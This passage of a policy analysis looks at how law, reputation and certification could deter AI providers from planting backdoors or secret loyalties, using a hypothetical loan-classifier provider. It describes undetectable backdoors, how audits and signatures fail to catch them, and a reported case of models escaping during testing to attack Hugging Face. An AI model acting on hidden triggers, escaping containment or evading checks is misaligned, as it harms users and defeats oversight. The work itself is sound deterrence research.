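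To get past the cap in England, the bank would have to prove deceit, which means that Snoogle made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the bank to rely on it. The bank would have to show only that this is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than in a criminal case. It could then recover all the loss caused directly by the deceit, including loss that nobody could have foreseen.

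Liability caps give a provider more reason to make tampering look like an accident. Snoogle would pay at most $3m if the backdoor looked like the ordinary weakness that honestly trained classifiers share, but $50m if the bank proved deceit, so it would be willing to spend a good deal on hiding the deceit.

Whether a customer can sue over a lie also depends on the wording of the contract. Courts in Delaware, whose law governs many American business contracts, will not protect a company from liability for deliberate lies in the contract. But if both sides agree that the customer relied only on what is in the contract, the customer may have no claim for lies told elsewhere, such as in a sales presentation. A careful bank would therefore make Snoogle state in the contract that, as far as Snoogle knows after a proper search, nobody at the company has deliberately hidden any behaviour in the classifier.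 It would also ask for the right to see the training records.

If an engineer acted alone, the bank could argue that Snoogle is responsible for what its employees do at work, but this would probably fail if someone outside the company had paid the engineer to plant the backdoor. In 2020 Britain's Supreme Court decided that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable when an employee published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job. The bank could still sue Snoogle for breach of contract, but the cap would then apply.

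### The case for tort law

Victims who have no contract with the provider have to rely on tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs such as deceit and negligence. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. To prove it, a victim has to show that the provider owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaking it, but does not have to show intent. A provider that kept no record of who altered its training data might be negligent even if nobody could show who planted a backdoor in the model.

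Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the threat of damages can push AI developers to take more care. American tort law already applies to them, and courts can judge each case on its merits instead of waiting for a regulator to update its rules. A company would also find it harder to influence many courts in many states than a single agency. Courts treat a breach of regulations as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that breaks the rules risks paying its victims as well as the government. They think this is especially useful when violations are hard for regulators to detect, as hidden behaviour is.

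Victims can sometimes prove fault without knowing how a model works. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior compares such cases to an autonomous car running a red light, where a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar rule for AI models. If a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, courts should let a jury consider the case even without further evidence that the developer was careless. A purchasing assistant that lied to its users to help one vendor would be a good candidate for this rule, because a human buyer who did the same would be committing fraud.

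Ramakrishnan also wants developers to owe a duty of care over financial and emotional harm when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. This would matter to the bank, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Both ideas are proposals for courts to adopt. They would make it easier to sue an honest provider whose model had acquired a loyalty by accident, and Polinsky and Shavell's analysis of mistaken punishment implies that this would weaken deterrence somewhat. This effect would be modest as long as courts limited negligence awards to compensation and kept heavier penalties for proven intent.

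Strict liability would go further and make the provider pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A provider in California therefore could not defeat a claim merely by saying that its model had developed a loyalty by itself, but it could still avoid the consequences of fraud by denying that it had planted the loyalty.

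Some of the weaknesses that van der Merwe and colleagues find in tort law are worse for hidden behaviour than for ordinary accidents. A victim has to connect the harm to a particular model, but if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A provider that hides its tampering intends to keep its victims from making that connection. Tort law also copes badly with harm to society at large, such as interference in elections, because no individual has suffered an injury that a court can easily value. A model secretly loyal to a politician might do this kind of harm. A claim can also take years to reach judgment if the parties do not settle it first.

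Like the corporate criminal law that Arlen studied, tort liability may discourage companies from looking for problems, because anything they write down could help people who later sue them. Ramakrishnan therefore calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators require companies to investigate and document risks, or treat companies that do so more favourably. They would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, and Ramakrishnan thinks regulation that applies before any harm occurs is urgently needed.

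### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes it much easier for some victims to claim compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected from 9 December. A 1985 directive still covers older products, but an older model can come under the new rules if an update substantially changes it.

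European Union law now treats software as a product, whether the customer runs a copy or uses it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove carelessness or dishonesty. A provider cannot limit this liability by contract, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce it. For example, if a burglar got in through a backdoor in a home-security system, the burglar's role would not reduce what the provider owed.

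Disclosure rules and legal presumptions help claimants who have no access to the provider's records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The text that the Council of the European Union (2024) published before adoption lists machine learning as a source of such complexity and states that claimants need not explain how an AI system works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

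These rules partly answer the worry that a guilty provider will keep no records. A court can order a provider to compile new documents from the evidence it has. If EU or national law required the product to log its own operation and the product could not, the court presumes a defect. But the court does not presume a defect merely because the provider lacks records that the law never required, such as a history of every change to the training data.

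A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. A company might claim this defence if an engineer planted an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, then left the company with the key. Courts would probably be unsympathetic because the company's own employee created the defect, but the text of the law does not expressly rule out the argument.

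The bank gains nothing from any of this, because only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Financial loss counts only if it results from one of these, and discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses when spending on a user's behalf. The article adds that JPMorgan leaves such losses with its customers.

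The rules therefore suit a backdoor that makes a car crash or deletes family photographs, but do little about one that steals money or biases advice. They also exempt free, open-source software that people supply outside any business. If a company builds such a model into a commercial product, these rules make the company liable for the resulting harm, but not whoever planted the backdoor. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on sale, so a backdoor first triggered after that could harm people who can no longer claim.

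National parliaments have to turn the Directive into law before people can rely on it against a company. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Someone harmed in Austria by a new AI product might have to rely on the old rules for a while.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to try again.

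### What an applicant could claim

If the bank raised its rates to cover the bad loans, no honest applicant could show how much of the increase was Snoogle's fault. An applicant would have a better case if Snoogle had also made the classifier refuse people with surnames common in one ethnic group.

A refused applicant has no contract with Snoogle. She could not easily sue it for deceit, because it told her nothing, or for negligence, because her loss is purely financial. The Product Liability Directive does not help her either, because it excludes both discrimination and purely financial loss.

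Her best claim is against the bank. Under Britain's Equality Act, a lender that treats people worse because of their race can be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal and lets applicants sue over discrimination, although she might struggle to show that a bank deceived by its supplier had discriminated on purpose. EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that this includes an explanation of how the system actually used their data. The bank could not give a true explanation because it would not know about the backdoor, but a run of refusals it could not explain might lead it to investigate.

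If the applicant won, the bank could try to recover the money from Snoogle, but the cap would again apply unless the bank proved deceit. Snoogle therefore factors in harm to third parties only if they sue the bank and the bank passes on the cost.

### Sony BMG and consumer-protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers without proving that the company meant to. It has to show only that the company made a misleading claim or omission that would matter to a reasonable consumer. For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain an order to stop but no fine, although each later breach of the order can cost the company more than $50,000. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can bring their own cases under state laws, which often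 do allow fines.

Both acted against Sony BMG, a record company that sold about 22 million music CDs containing hidden software to prevent copying. One of the two programs hid its own files on the buyer's computer, a technique typical of rootkits, a type of malicious software. The licence that buyers accepted did not mention it. The software also opened security holes that viruses soon exploited. Security researcher Mark Russinovich exposed it in October 2005. Sony BMG first denied that it was harmful, then recalled the affected discs.

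Texas sued within three weeks, under a new law against spyware that allowed penalties of $100,000 for each violation. Penalties at that rate on millions of discs would have been ruinous, but Sony BMG agreed to pay Texas and California just $750,000 each and a group of about 40 other states $4.25m. In January 2007 it settled with the FTC, agreeing to pay up to $150 to each consumer whose computer was damaged by attempts to remove the software, and to disclose such software clearly in future. Buyers who joined a class action could get a replacement disc, plus either free music or $7.50 and a free album. Nobody faced criminal charges in the United States.

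Sony BMG's payments to the states come to about 26 cents a disc. An expert had published the evidence and the company's name was on the packaging, so detection and attribution had both succeeded. The penalty was small because the authorities settled for a tiny part of what the law allowed. The recall and the bad publicity may have hurt the company more.

Sony BMG's case took 15 months from exposure to the FTC settlement, but courts can become involved sooner. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out onto the public internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 29 September, the public-interest law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. Lotz reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further unauthorised access to computers. The group alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused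 the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state accuses the company of deficient safety procedures, knowingly testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading the public. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and open effort to deal with such behaviour, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack.

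Both suits concern carelessness, recklessness and what OpenAI told the public, and neither alleges that OpenAI planted the behaviour. OpenAI had itself said that its models were responsible for the attack, whereas a provider accused of hiding a backdoor would dispute almost everything. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Still, the two cases suggest that a major provider caught planting a backdoor would be in court within months, and the requests to preserve documents would make it risky to destroy the evidence.

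### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

European regulators can impose larger fines, but many of the relevant duties have not yet taken effect. The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that this postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, including credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to technical standards falling behind schedule.

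The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026. The percentages are of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the higher of the two limits generally applies.

| Rules | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | Since February 2025, with fines since August 2025 | €35m or 7% |
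| AI Act: general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | €15m or 3% |
| AI Act: high-risk uses, such as credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 | €15m or 3% |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | €15m or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited weaknesses | Since 11 September 2026, with fines from 11 December 2027 | €15m or 2.5% |
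| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and maintenance | From 11 December 2027 | €15m or 2.5% |

Snoogle's classifier will be a high-risk system because it decides whether people get credit. Before selling it, Snoogle will have to put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. One requirement is to protect the system, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make it err. Applications like the one for £20,013 are such inputs, so a regulator could fine Snoogle for inadequate protection without proving that it planted anything. But if Snoogle sells the classifier before December 2027, these rules will apply only if Snoogle significantly changes the design afterwards.

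EU rules require providers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Concealing a secret loyalty could break that requirement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by examining models, restricting their sale and fining providers, including for refusing to supply information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The power to demand access should help most with attribution, because investigators may get closer to the training records than a customer could. The Commission may lack the staff to use this power often, as its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

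The heaviest fines are for banned practices, which include using deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Offering a model that secretly steers its users towards a politician or an unsuitable investment might qualify. A regulator would have to show that the steering seriously impaired users' ability to make an informed choice, which would be hard if the bias was as small as those Finke and Casper measured.

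Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a weakness in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more details within 72. This applies to products already on sale. If Snoogle had planted a backdoor, it would be unlikely to report it, but its silence would be a separate offence. If an investigator found messages showing that managers knew borrowers were using the trigger, nobody would need to establish who had planted the backdoor. The Act covers a classifier that the bank runs as a file, but probably not one that it uses purely as an online service.

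### Whether the penalties are large enough

A court could confiscate Snoogle's $20m gain. Snoogle would also owe $60m in compensation if every victim claimed successfully, and an American court could fine it up to $120m for wire fraud. Together these come to $200m. At the original one-in-ten chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $20m, the same amount the scheme earns. The $400m penalty in the earlier examples therefore assumes another $200m in losses from other sources.

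Punitive damages, which some courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct, could supply much of it in the United States. The Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and an award of three times the compensation would add $180m. English courts award them far less readily, and courts in many European countries hardly award them at all. If Snoogle faced only confiscation, compensation and a €15m fine under the AI Act, the total would be less than $100m, and the chance of punishment would have to be more than one in five to deter it.

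Claims that are easier to prove do not close the gap. Suppose the bank drops the fraud claim and sues only for breach of contract, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. With the cap at $3m and a one-in-five chance that anyone discovers the backdoor, Snoogle's expected loss from that claim is 0.2 × 0.7 × $3m = $0.42m. All of these calculations also depend on Snoogle having the money to pay.

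## What a provider loses when its reputation suffers

Snoogle's confiscated gain, compensation and fines came to about $200m, half of the $400m penalty assumed in the earlier examples. Lost business could make up the other half. A bank that suspects Snoogle can also stop buying from it without proving intent to anyone. A damaged reputation may therefore punish guilty providers whom prosecutors cannot convict, but it may also ruin innocent ones.

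### Why trust is worth money

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when repeat business would keep a firm honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, customers cannot check quality before they buy. A firm can sell a poor product at the price of a good one, but only once, because every customer hears about it by the next round of purchases and never trusts the firm again. The firm therefore stays honest if the future profit from being trusted, discounted to the present, exceeds the gain from cheating once.

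If the firm earns an extra profit *π* every year for as long as customers trust it, and discounts future money at a rate *r*, that trust is worth *π* ÷ *r*. With certain exposure, honesty pays when

*π* ÷ *r* > *G*.

At a discount rate of 10%, Snoogle would forgo a $20m scheme that was certain to be exposed if the company earned more than $2m a year while trusted. If the chance of exposure were only one in five, Snoogle would have to earn more than $10m a year for the scheme not to be worthwhile. For lost business to make up the missing $200m, exposure would have to cost Snoogle $20m of profit every year from then on.

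A firm that loses its reputation stands to lose the profit it earns above the costs it could recover by doing something else. Under perfect competition, prices fall until this profit disappears. A firm then has nothing to lose by cheating and, in Klein and Leffler's model, always cheats. They conclude that customers have to pay more than the competitive price to make honesty worthwhile. A provider competing on price with several near-identical models may therefore have little reason to protect its reputation, however large its sales. Spending that a firm cannot recover helps to keep it honest. A disgraced provider could rent out its computers, for example, but could not recover what it had spent on advertising its brand.

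Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm they are dealing with, that they warn one another at no cost, and that a firm that cheats cannot start again under a new name. If news of cheating spreads poorly, customers forget it, or new customers keep arriving who haven't heard it, cheating becomes more profitable and a higher price premium is needed to deter it. If customers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry loses sales instead of the firm that cheated.

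### When reputation can discipline an AI service

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, studied providers that charge for one AI model and answer with a cheaper one. In the services they examined, the provider pays a deposit, a checker reruns a random share of the queries, and the service confiscates part of the deposit whenever a check exposes a substitute. Let *c* be the chance of a check, *α* the share of the deposit confiscated, *D* the deposit and *g* the saving from cheating. Designers usually require only that

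*c* × *α* × *D* ≥ *g*.

That is the basic condition for deterrence applied to a single decision. It fails when the provider can cheat repeatedly, because each confiscation shrinks the deposit and so reduces the next penalty, while the saving stays the same. Shang and colleagues show that honesty requires at least

*c* × *α* × *D* ≥ *g* × (1 + *δcα* ÷ (1 − *δ*)).

The provider's patience, *δ*, ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how likely the provider is to remain in the service for another day. Three existing systems passed the first test and failed the second. A provider that always cheated on one of these systems would earn an estimated 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. Cheating could also become more profitable than honesty if customers respond to a scandal by moving a fifth of their orders elsewhere, because the provider then has less to lose from the next scandal.

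In simulations, confiscating the whole deposit after one failed check made every cheating strategy heavily unprofitable. But the same model can give different answers on different hardware, so checks are imprecise, and an honest provider could lose its whole deposit through a false alarm. Shang and colleagues instead propose checking suspicious-looking providers more often, confiscating more from those with bad records, and waiting before returning a departing provider's deposit.

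Under this scheme, honesty beats cheating at any steady rate above a chosen minimum if *δ* is high enough. The threshold was about 0.93 in the main calculation, which corresponds to a provider that expects to stay for roughly 15 days. Real operators typically stay for months. The threshold fell to between 0.79 and 0.92 when the calculation used measurements of how visible substitution is. These measurements came from comparing nine pairs of open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Answers looked more suspicious the more often the provider cheated, and much cheaper substitutes were easier to spot.

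The scheme fails if cheating more makes a provider less likely to be caught. The provider could then lower its penalties by cheating more, and "no reputation-based mechanism can deter" it, according to the paper. A substitute model that matched the promised one on every signal but cost less to run would also defeat much of the scheme, leaving only the random checks.

Those checks would not expose Snoogle, because rerunning a query only shows whether the provider used the promised model. If the promised model itself has a backdoor, the rerun gives the same answer.

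Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, found a more general limit on schemes that rely on pass-or-fail audits. If a profitable form of cheating does not raise the chance of failing, no combination of rewards, deposits and reputation based on the results can deter it. If it does, the condition for deterrence is the same as the earlier one for when innocent providers are sometimes punished, except that the penalty now includes the discounted loss of reputation. Suppose 3% of honest classifiers fail an audit and a crude backdoor raises this to 8%. Failing would have to cost Snoogle at least $20m ÷ 0.05 = $400m to deter it. An undetectable backdoor does not raise the failure rate, so the threat of losing even the most valuable reputation in the industry would not deter Snoogle from using one. Qazi's result does not rule out deterrence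 through evidence from outside the audit, such as a report from a borrower.

### Measuring lost trust through share prices

Much of the evidence on reputational penalties comes from share prices. Researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then compare this with how they moved when news of its misconduct broke. If the shares would normally have risen 1% but fell 4%, the abnormal loss is 5%. They then subtract costs unrelated to trust, mainly fines and damages. They attribute the rest to lost reputation, reasoning that investors expect customers to buy less and lenders and suppliers to demand better terms.

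*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average. The 384 with enough data lost $152.5bn in total. Legal penalties accounted for 8.8% of this, and the correction of share prices that the false accounts had inflated accounted for another 24.5%. The remaining 66.6%, about $101.5bn, was the estimated loss from damaged reputation, about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

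Besides lost customers, this remainder includes the time managers spend on the investigation, the cost of new controls, and possibly higher interest on loans. Investors may also have expected larger or smaller fines than the company eventually paid, but Karpoff and colleagues assume that these errors cancel out on average. They think their method probably understates the damage, since 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended. Every company in the sample had been caught, so the figures cannot show how many others stayed honest because they feared similar losses. The method also cannot measure the losses of a provider whose shares are not publicly traded.

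In the United States, news of a case can emerge over several years, so it is hard to know which share price movements to count. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this difficulty by using British cases. Until about 2011, British regulators normally announced the misconduct and the penalty together, after the investigation had ended, and private lawsuits seldom followed. Of 341 announcements between 2001 and 2011, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. The study used 40 of these, excluding cases where news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or other events could have moved the share price.

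Shares fell by an average of 1.68% over the three days around the announcement, and the estimated reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines. Larger companies lost proportionately less. The reputational loss did not clearly depend on the size of the fine, so multiplying Snoogle's fine by seven or nine would not be a reliable way to estimate its loss.

A share of the firm's value is a better guide, though the two studies' estimates differ widely. In the American cases, reputation accounted for two-thirds of a 38% fall, or about a quarter of the company's value. If Snoogle were worth $800m, it would lose about $200m, which is the amount needed. In the British cases that harmed customers or investors, shares fell by only 2.62%, which for Snoogle would be about $21m before subtracting any fine.

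Neither group closely resembles Snoogle. False accounts deceive investors, who set the share price and may doubt everything else the company has told them. The British cases included misleading advertisements and late announcements, which are much less alarming than a backdoor. The average company in those cases was also worth more than £23bn. Snoogle's loss would probably be larger than the British figure, but there is no good reason to assume it would be as large as the American one. Armour and colleagues also cite a large sample of American lawsuits in which reputational losses were smaller than in earlier research, perhaps because the sample included less serious cases.

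### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Armour and colleagues divided their 40 cases by victim. In 26, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. Shares fell 2.62% in the first group and rose 0.24% in the second, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. The second group is small, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers added back up to 40 excluded cases.

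A customer who learns that a supplier cheats its customers has a direct reason to leave. If the supplier harmed only strangers, the customer may disapprove but keep buying, because the product is as good as before.

Pollution is a clear example of harm to strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when news of their violations broke, but only about as much as the legal penalties would cost them. The asset manager Mirova, summarising the study, puts the average share loss at 0.62% and the average legal penalty at 2.26% of market value in cases with penalty data. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) replicated the result and found no significant reputational penalty in newer cases either.

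Studies disagree about how much bribery cases damage a company's reputation. *Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) estimated that American enforcement against companies for bribing foreign officials caused a negligible loss of reputation. On average, the companies that were caught had not lost money on the bribes, even after paying the penalties. By contrast, *Corporate Reputation's Invisible Hand* attributed 81.8% of shareholders' losses in bribery cases between 1978 and 2010 to reputational damage. The estimates may differ partly because some bribery cases also involve financial fraud, which cheats investors. *Foreign Bribery* treats those cases as a separate group.

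This evidence suggests that an AI model provider would probably lose far more business for hidden behaviour that cheats its customers than for hidden behaviour that harms third parties. The bank would have strong reason to drop a supplier whose backdoor had cost it money, but less reason to drop one whose classifier secretly refused applicants with certain surnames, particularly if those applicants never sued. A company would likewise have less reason to drop the supplier of a model that served it well but secretly steered the public towards a politician.

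The difference may be smaller for AI than for pollution, because a provider has to deceive its customers even when it intends to harm somebody else. A bank that found the bias against certain surnames might reasonably ask what else Snoogle had hidden, whereas a factory's customers learn nothing comparable from a spill.

Legal penalties can make up for weak reputational ones, as they largely do for pollution, where regulators can fine companies and order them to clean up. Third parties harmed by an AI model have much weaker claims, as in the case of the refused loan applicant. Providers may therefore have the least to fear from courts and customers when their hidden behaviour harms third parties.

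### Volkswagen

The best-known case of hidden behaviour in a mass-market product harmed both third parties and customers. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. Volkswagen exposed the public to the fumes and cheated its customers, many of whom had paid extra for what it advertised as "clean diesel".

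Volkswagen's emissions scheme lasted about seven years in the American market before outsiders exposed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on the road. The group expected American diesels to be clean and was not looking for fraud. The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. The engineers needed only a few cars and portable equipment. A customer with a copy of an AI model can likewise test it wherever they choose, whereas the provider of an online service can change the model's behaviour when it suspects a test.

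Fines, repairs, buybacks and compensation have cost Volkswagen more than €30bn. Lost sales are harder to find. The Volkswagen brand sold about 367,000 cars in the United States in 2014 and 323,000 in 2016, a fall of 12%, but diesels, which it had stopped selling there, had made up about a fifth of its sales. Worldwide, the group's sales fell from 10.1 million in 2014 to 9.9 million in 2015, then rose to 10.3 million in 2016, when it overtook Toyota to become the world's largest carmaker.

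Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, roughly €25bn, in two trading days. Its legal costs eventually exceeded that, so subtracting them from the initial fall leaves no loss to attribute to reputation. This check is rough, because investors could not yet know the legal costs, which Volkswagen paid over many years. The result still fits the pattern for environmental offences, and suggests that Volkswagen's customers were fairly forgiving even though it had deceived them too. Generous buybacks of cars in America may have helped.

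Rivals lost sales as well. Rüdiger Bachmann and other economists estimated that the scandal reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars by about 105,000, worth $7.7bn. They attributed this mainly to damage to the shared reputation of German carmakers. Buyers' suspicion was partly justified, since Daimler, which made Mercedes and Smart cars, paid $1.5bn in 2020 to settle American claims that its diesels had cheated too. When buyers blame a whole group, the guilty firm bears only part of the reputational damage it causes and so has too little reason to avoid it. An AI provider caught planting a backdoor might similarly drive customers away from every provider in its country, or from every provider of the same kind of model.

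### Whether customers would notice

Customers can punish a provider only for behaviour they notice. They sometimes notice when a model gets worse, but have trouble telling why. In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give poorer answers. At the worst point, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Users complained for weeks, and some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately making answers worse to save money. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand, and admitted that its own tests had failed to show the problem users were reporting. Its detailed explanation is plausible, but customers could not check it.

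Substitution is also hard to detect from a single answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial online services with those of Meta's original Llama models and found measurable differences at 11 of them. Some of the differences could have come from compressing the models to save memory, which many services disclose, so the test does not prove that 11 services cheated. The test also requires a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which nobody outside the provider has when the model is secret.

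*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, often to people who cannot buy them directly. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. In tests of three of them, about 46% of model identity checks failed. If researchers whose results depend on using the right model did not notice, ordinary businesses probably won't either. A reseller that loses its reputation can also reopen under another name, which violates one of Klein and Leffler's assumptions.

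Even reputable companies do not always disclose whose models their products contain. In March 2026 the coding tool Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user spotted the model's name in a technical identifier within about a day. Cursor said its own further training accounted for most of the computing that went into Composer 2, and one of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said the use was authorised. Nobody showed that the model contained hidden behaviour, but a company that had decided not to use Chinese models could have been using one without knowing it.

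If such a base model contained a backdoor, customers would blame the company whose brand they saw. That company would have a strong reason to vet its supplier, and could drop that supplier afterwards. The supplier would lose little if few people knew which products contained its model. If the model is open and free to download, the supplier may not even know who uses it.

### Whether they would leave

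Customers who notice a problem may still stay, because replacing a model means rewriting instructions, repeating tests and, for a bank, convincing its own risk managers that the new system works. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of respondents had changed model provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Many of those who stayed may have been content, so these figures don't show that the difficulty of switching kept them. Customers could leave much faster if they already use several providers or have software that can send queries to any of them.

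Some large suppliers lose little when their reputation suffers. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that companies accused of defrauding the American military lost market value and government business if they were outside the top 100 contractors. The top 100 lost almost none of either, even when the study controlled for company size and the nature of the fraud. A buyer that depends on a few suppliers may be unable to follow through on a threat to leave. The few laboratories that train the most capable models could have the same protection, but less of it where a rival's model would do the job nearly as well.

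Public suspicion has not always deterred buyers of AI. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200m, within days of users noticing that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions. Grok had praised Hitler in public posts earlier that month. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to a US government evaluation, although several governments had by then barred DeepSeek from official devices. Neither company had been shown to have hidden malicious behaviour in its models, so these cases are weak evidence of how customers would react to proof. But they suggest that many buyers will put up with doubt if a model is cheap or good enough.

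Suppose Snoogle's trusted business is worth $200m, but only 30% of it would disappear after a scandal. The reputational penalty falls to $60m. Adding the $200m that an American court could impose brings the total penalty to $260m. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $26m, which is still more than the $20m gain. In the European example, where the legal penalties came to less than $100m, the expected penalty would be less than $16m, and the backdoor would be profitable.

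## Certification and audits

Few banks could examine Snoogle's classifier thoroughly, but they could ask for a certificate, a formal statement by an outside body that the classifier, or Snoogle's way of making it, meets a standard. A certificate helps to deter Snoogle if the work behind it raises the detection probability, *p*, or the chance of proving who planted a backdoor, *q*. But a certificate that only makes the bank more confident can weaken deterrence. Suppose the bank's own checks would find the backdoor one time in five, and the certifier's one time in 20. If the bank trusts the certificate and drops its own checks, Snoogle's expected penalty falls from $40m to $10m on the original figures, and the $20m scheme becomes profitable.

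### Origin, process and behaviour

A certificate can cover where a model came from, how the provider made it, or how it behaves.

The usual evidence of origin is a digital signature. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the model file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file has not changed since it was signed. This protects the bank against a criminal who swaps the file on its way from Snoogle, but not against Snoogle itself, which would sign the classifier after planting the backdoor. "Jia Tan" put valid signatures on the releases of XZ Utils that contained a backdoor.

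A provider can also supply a list of components, naming the base model, datasets and software it used. Cursor's customers would have learned from a complete list that Composer 2 started from a Chinese model. But the provider writes the list, so a dishonest provider can leave things out.

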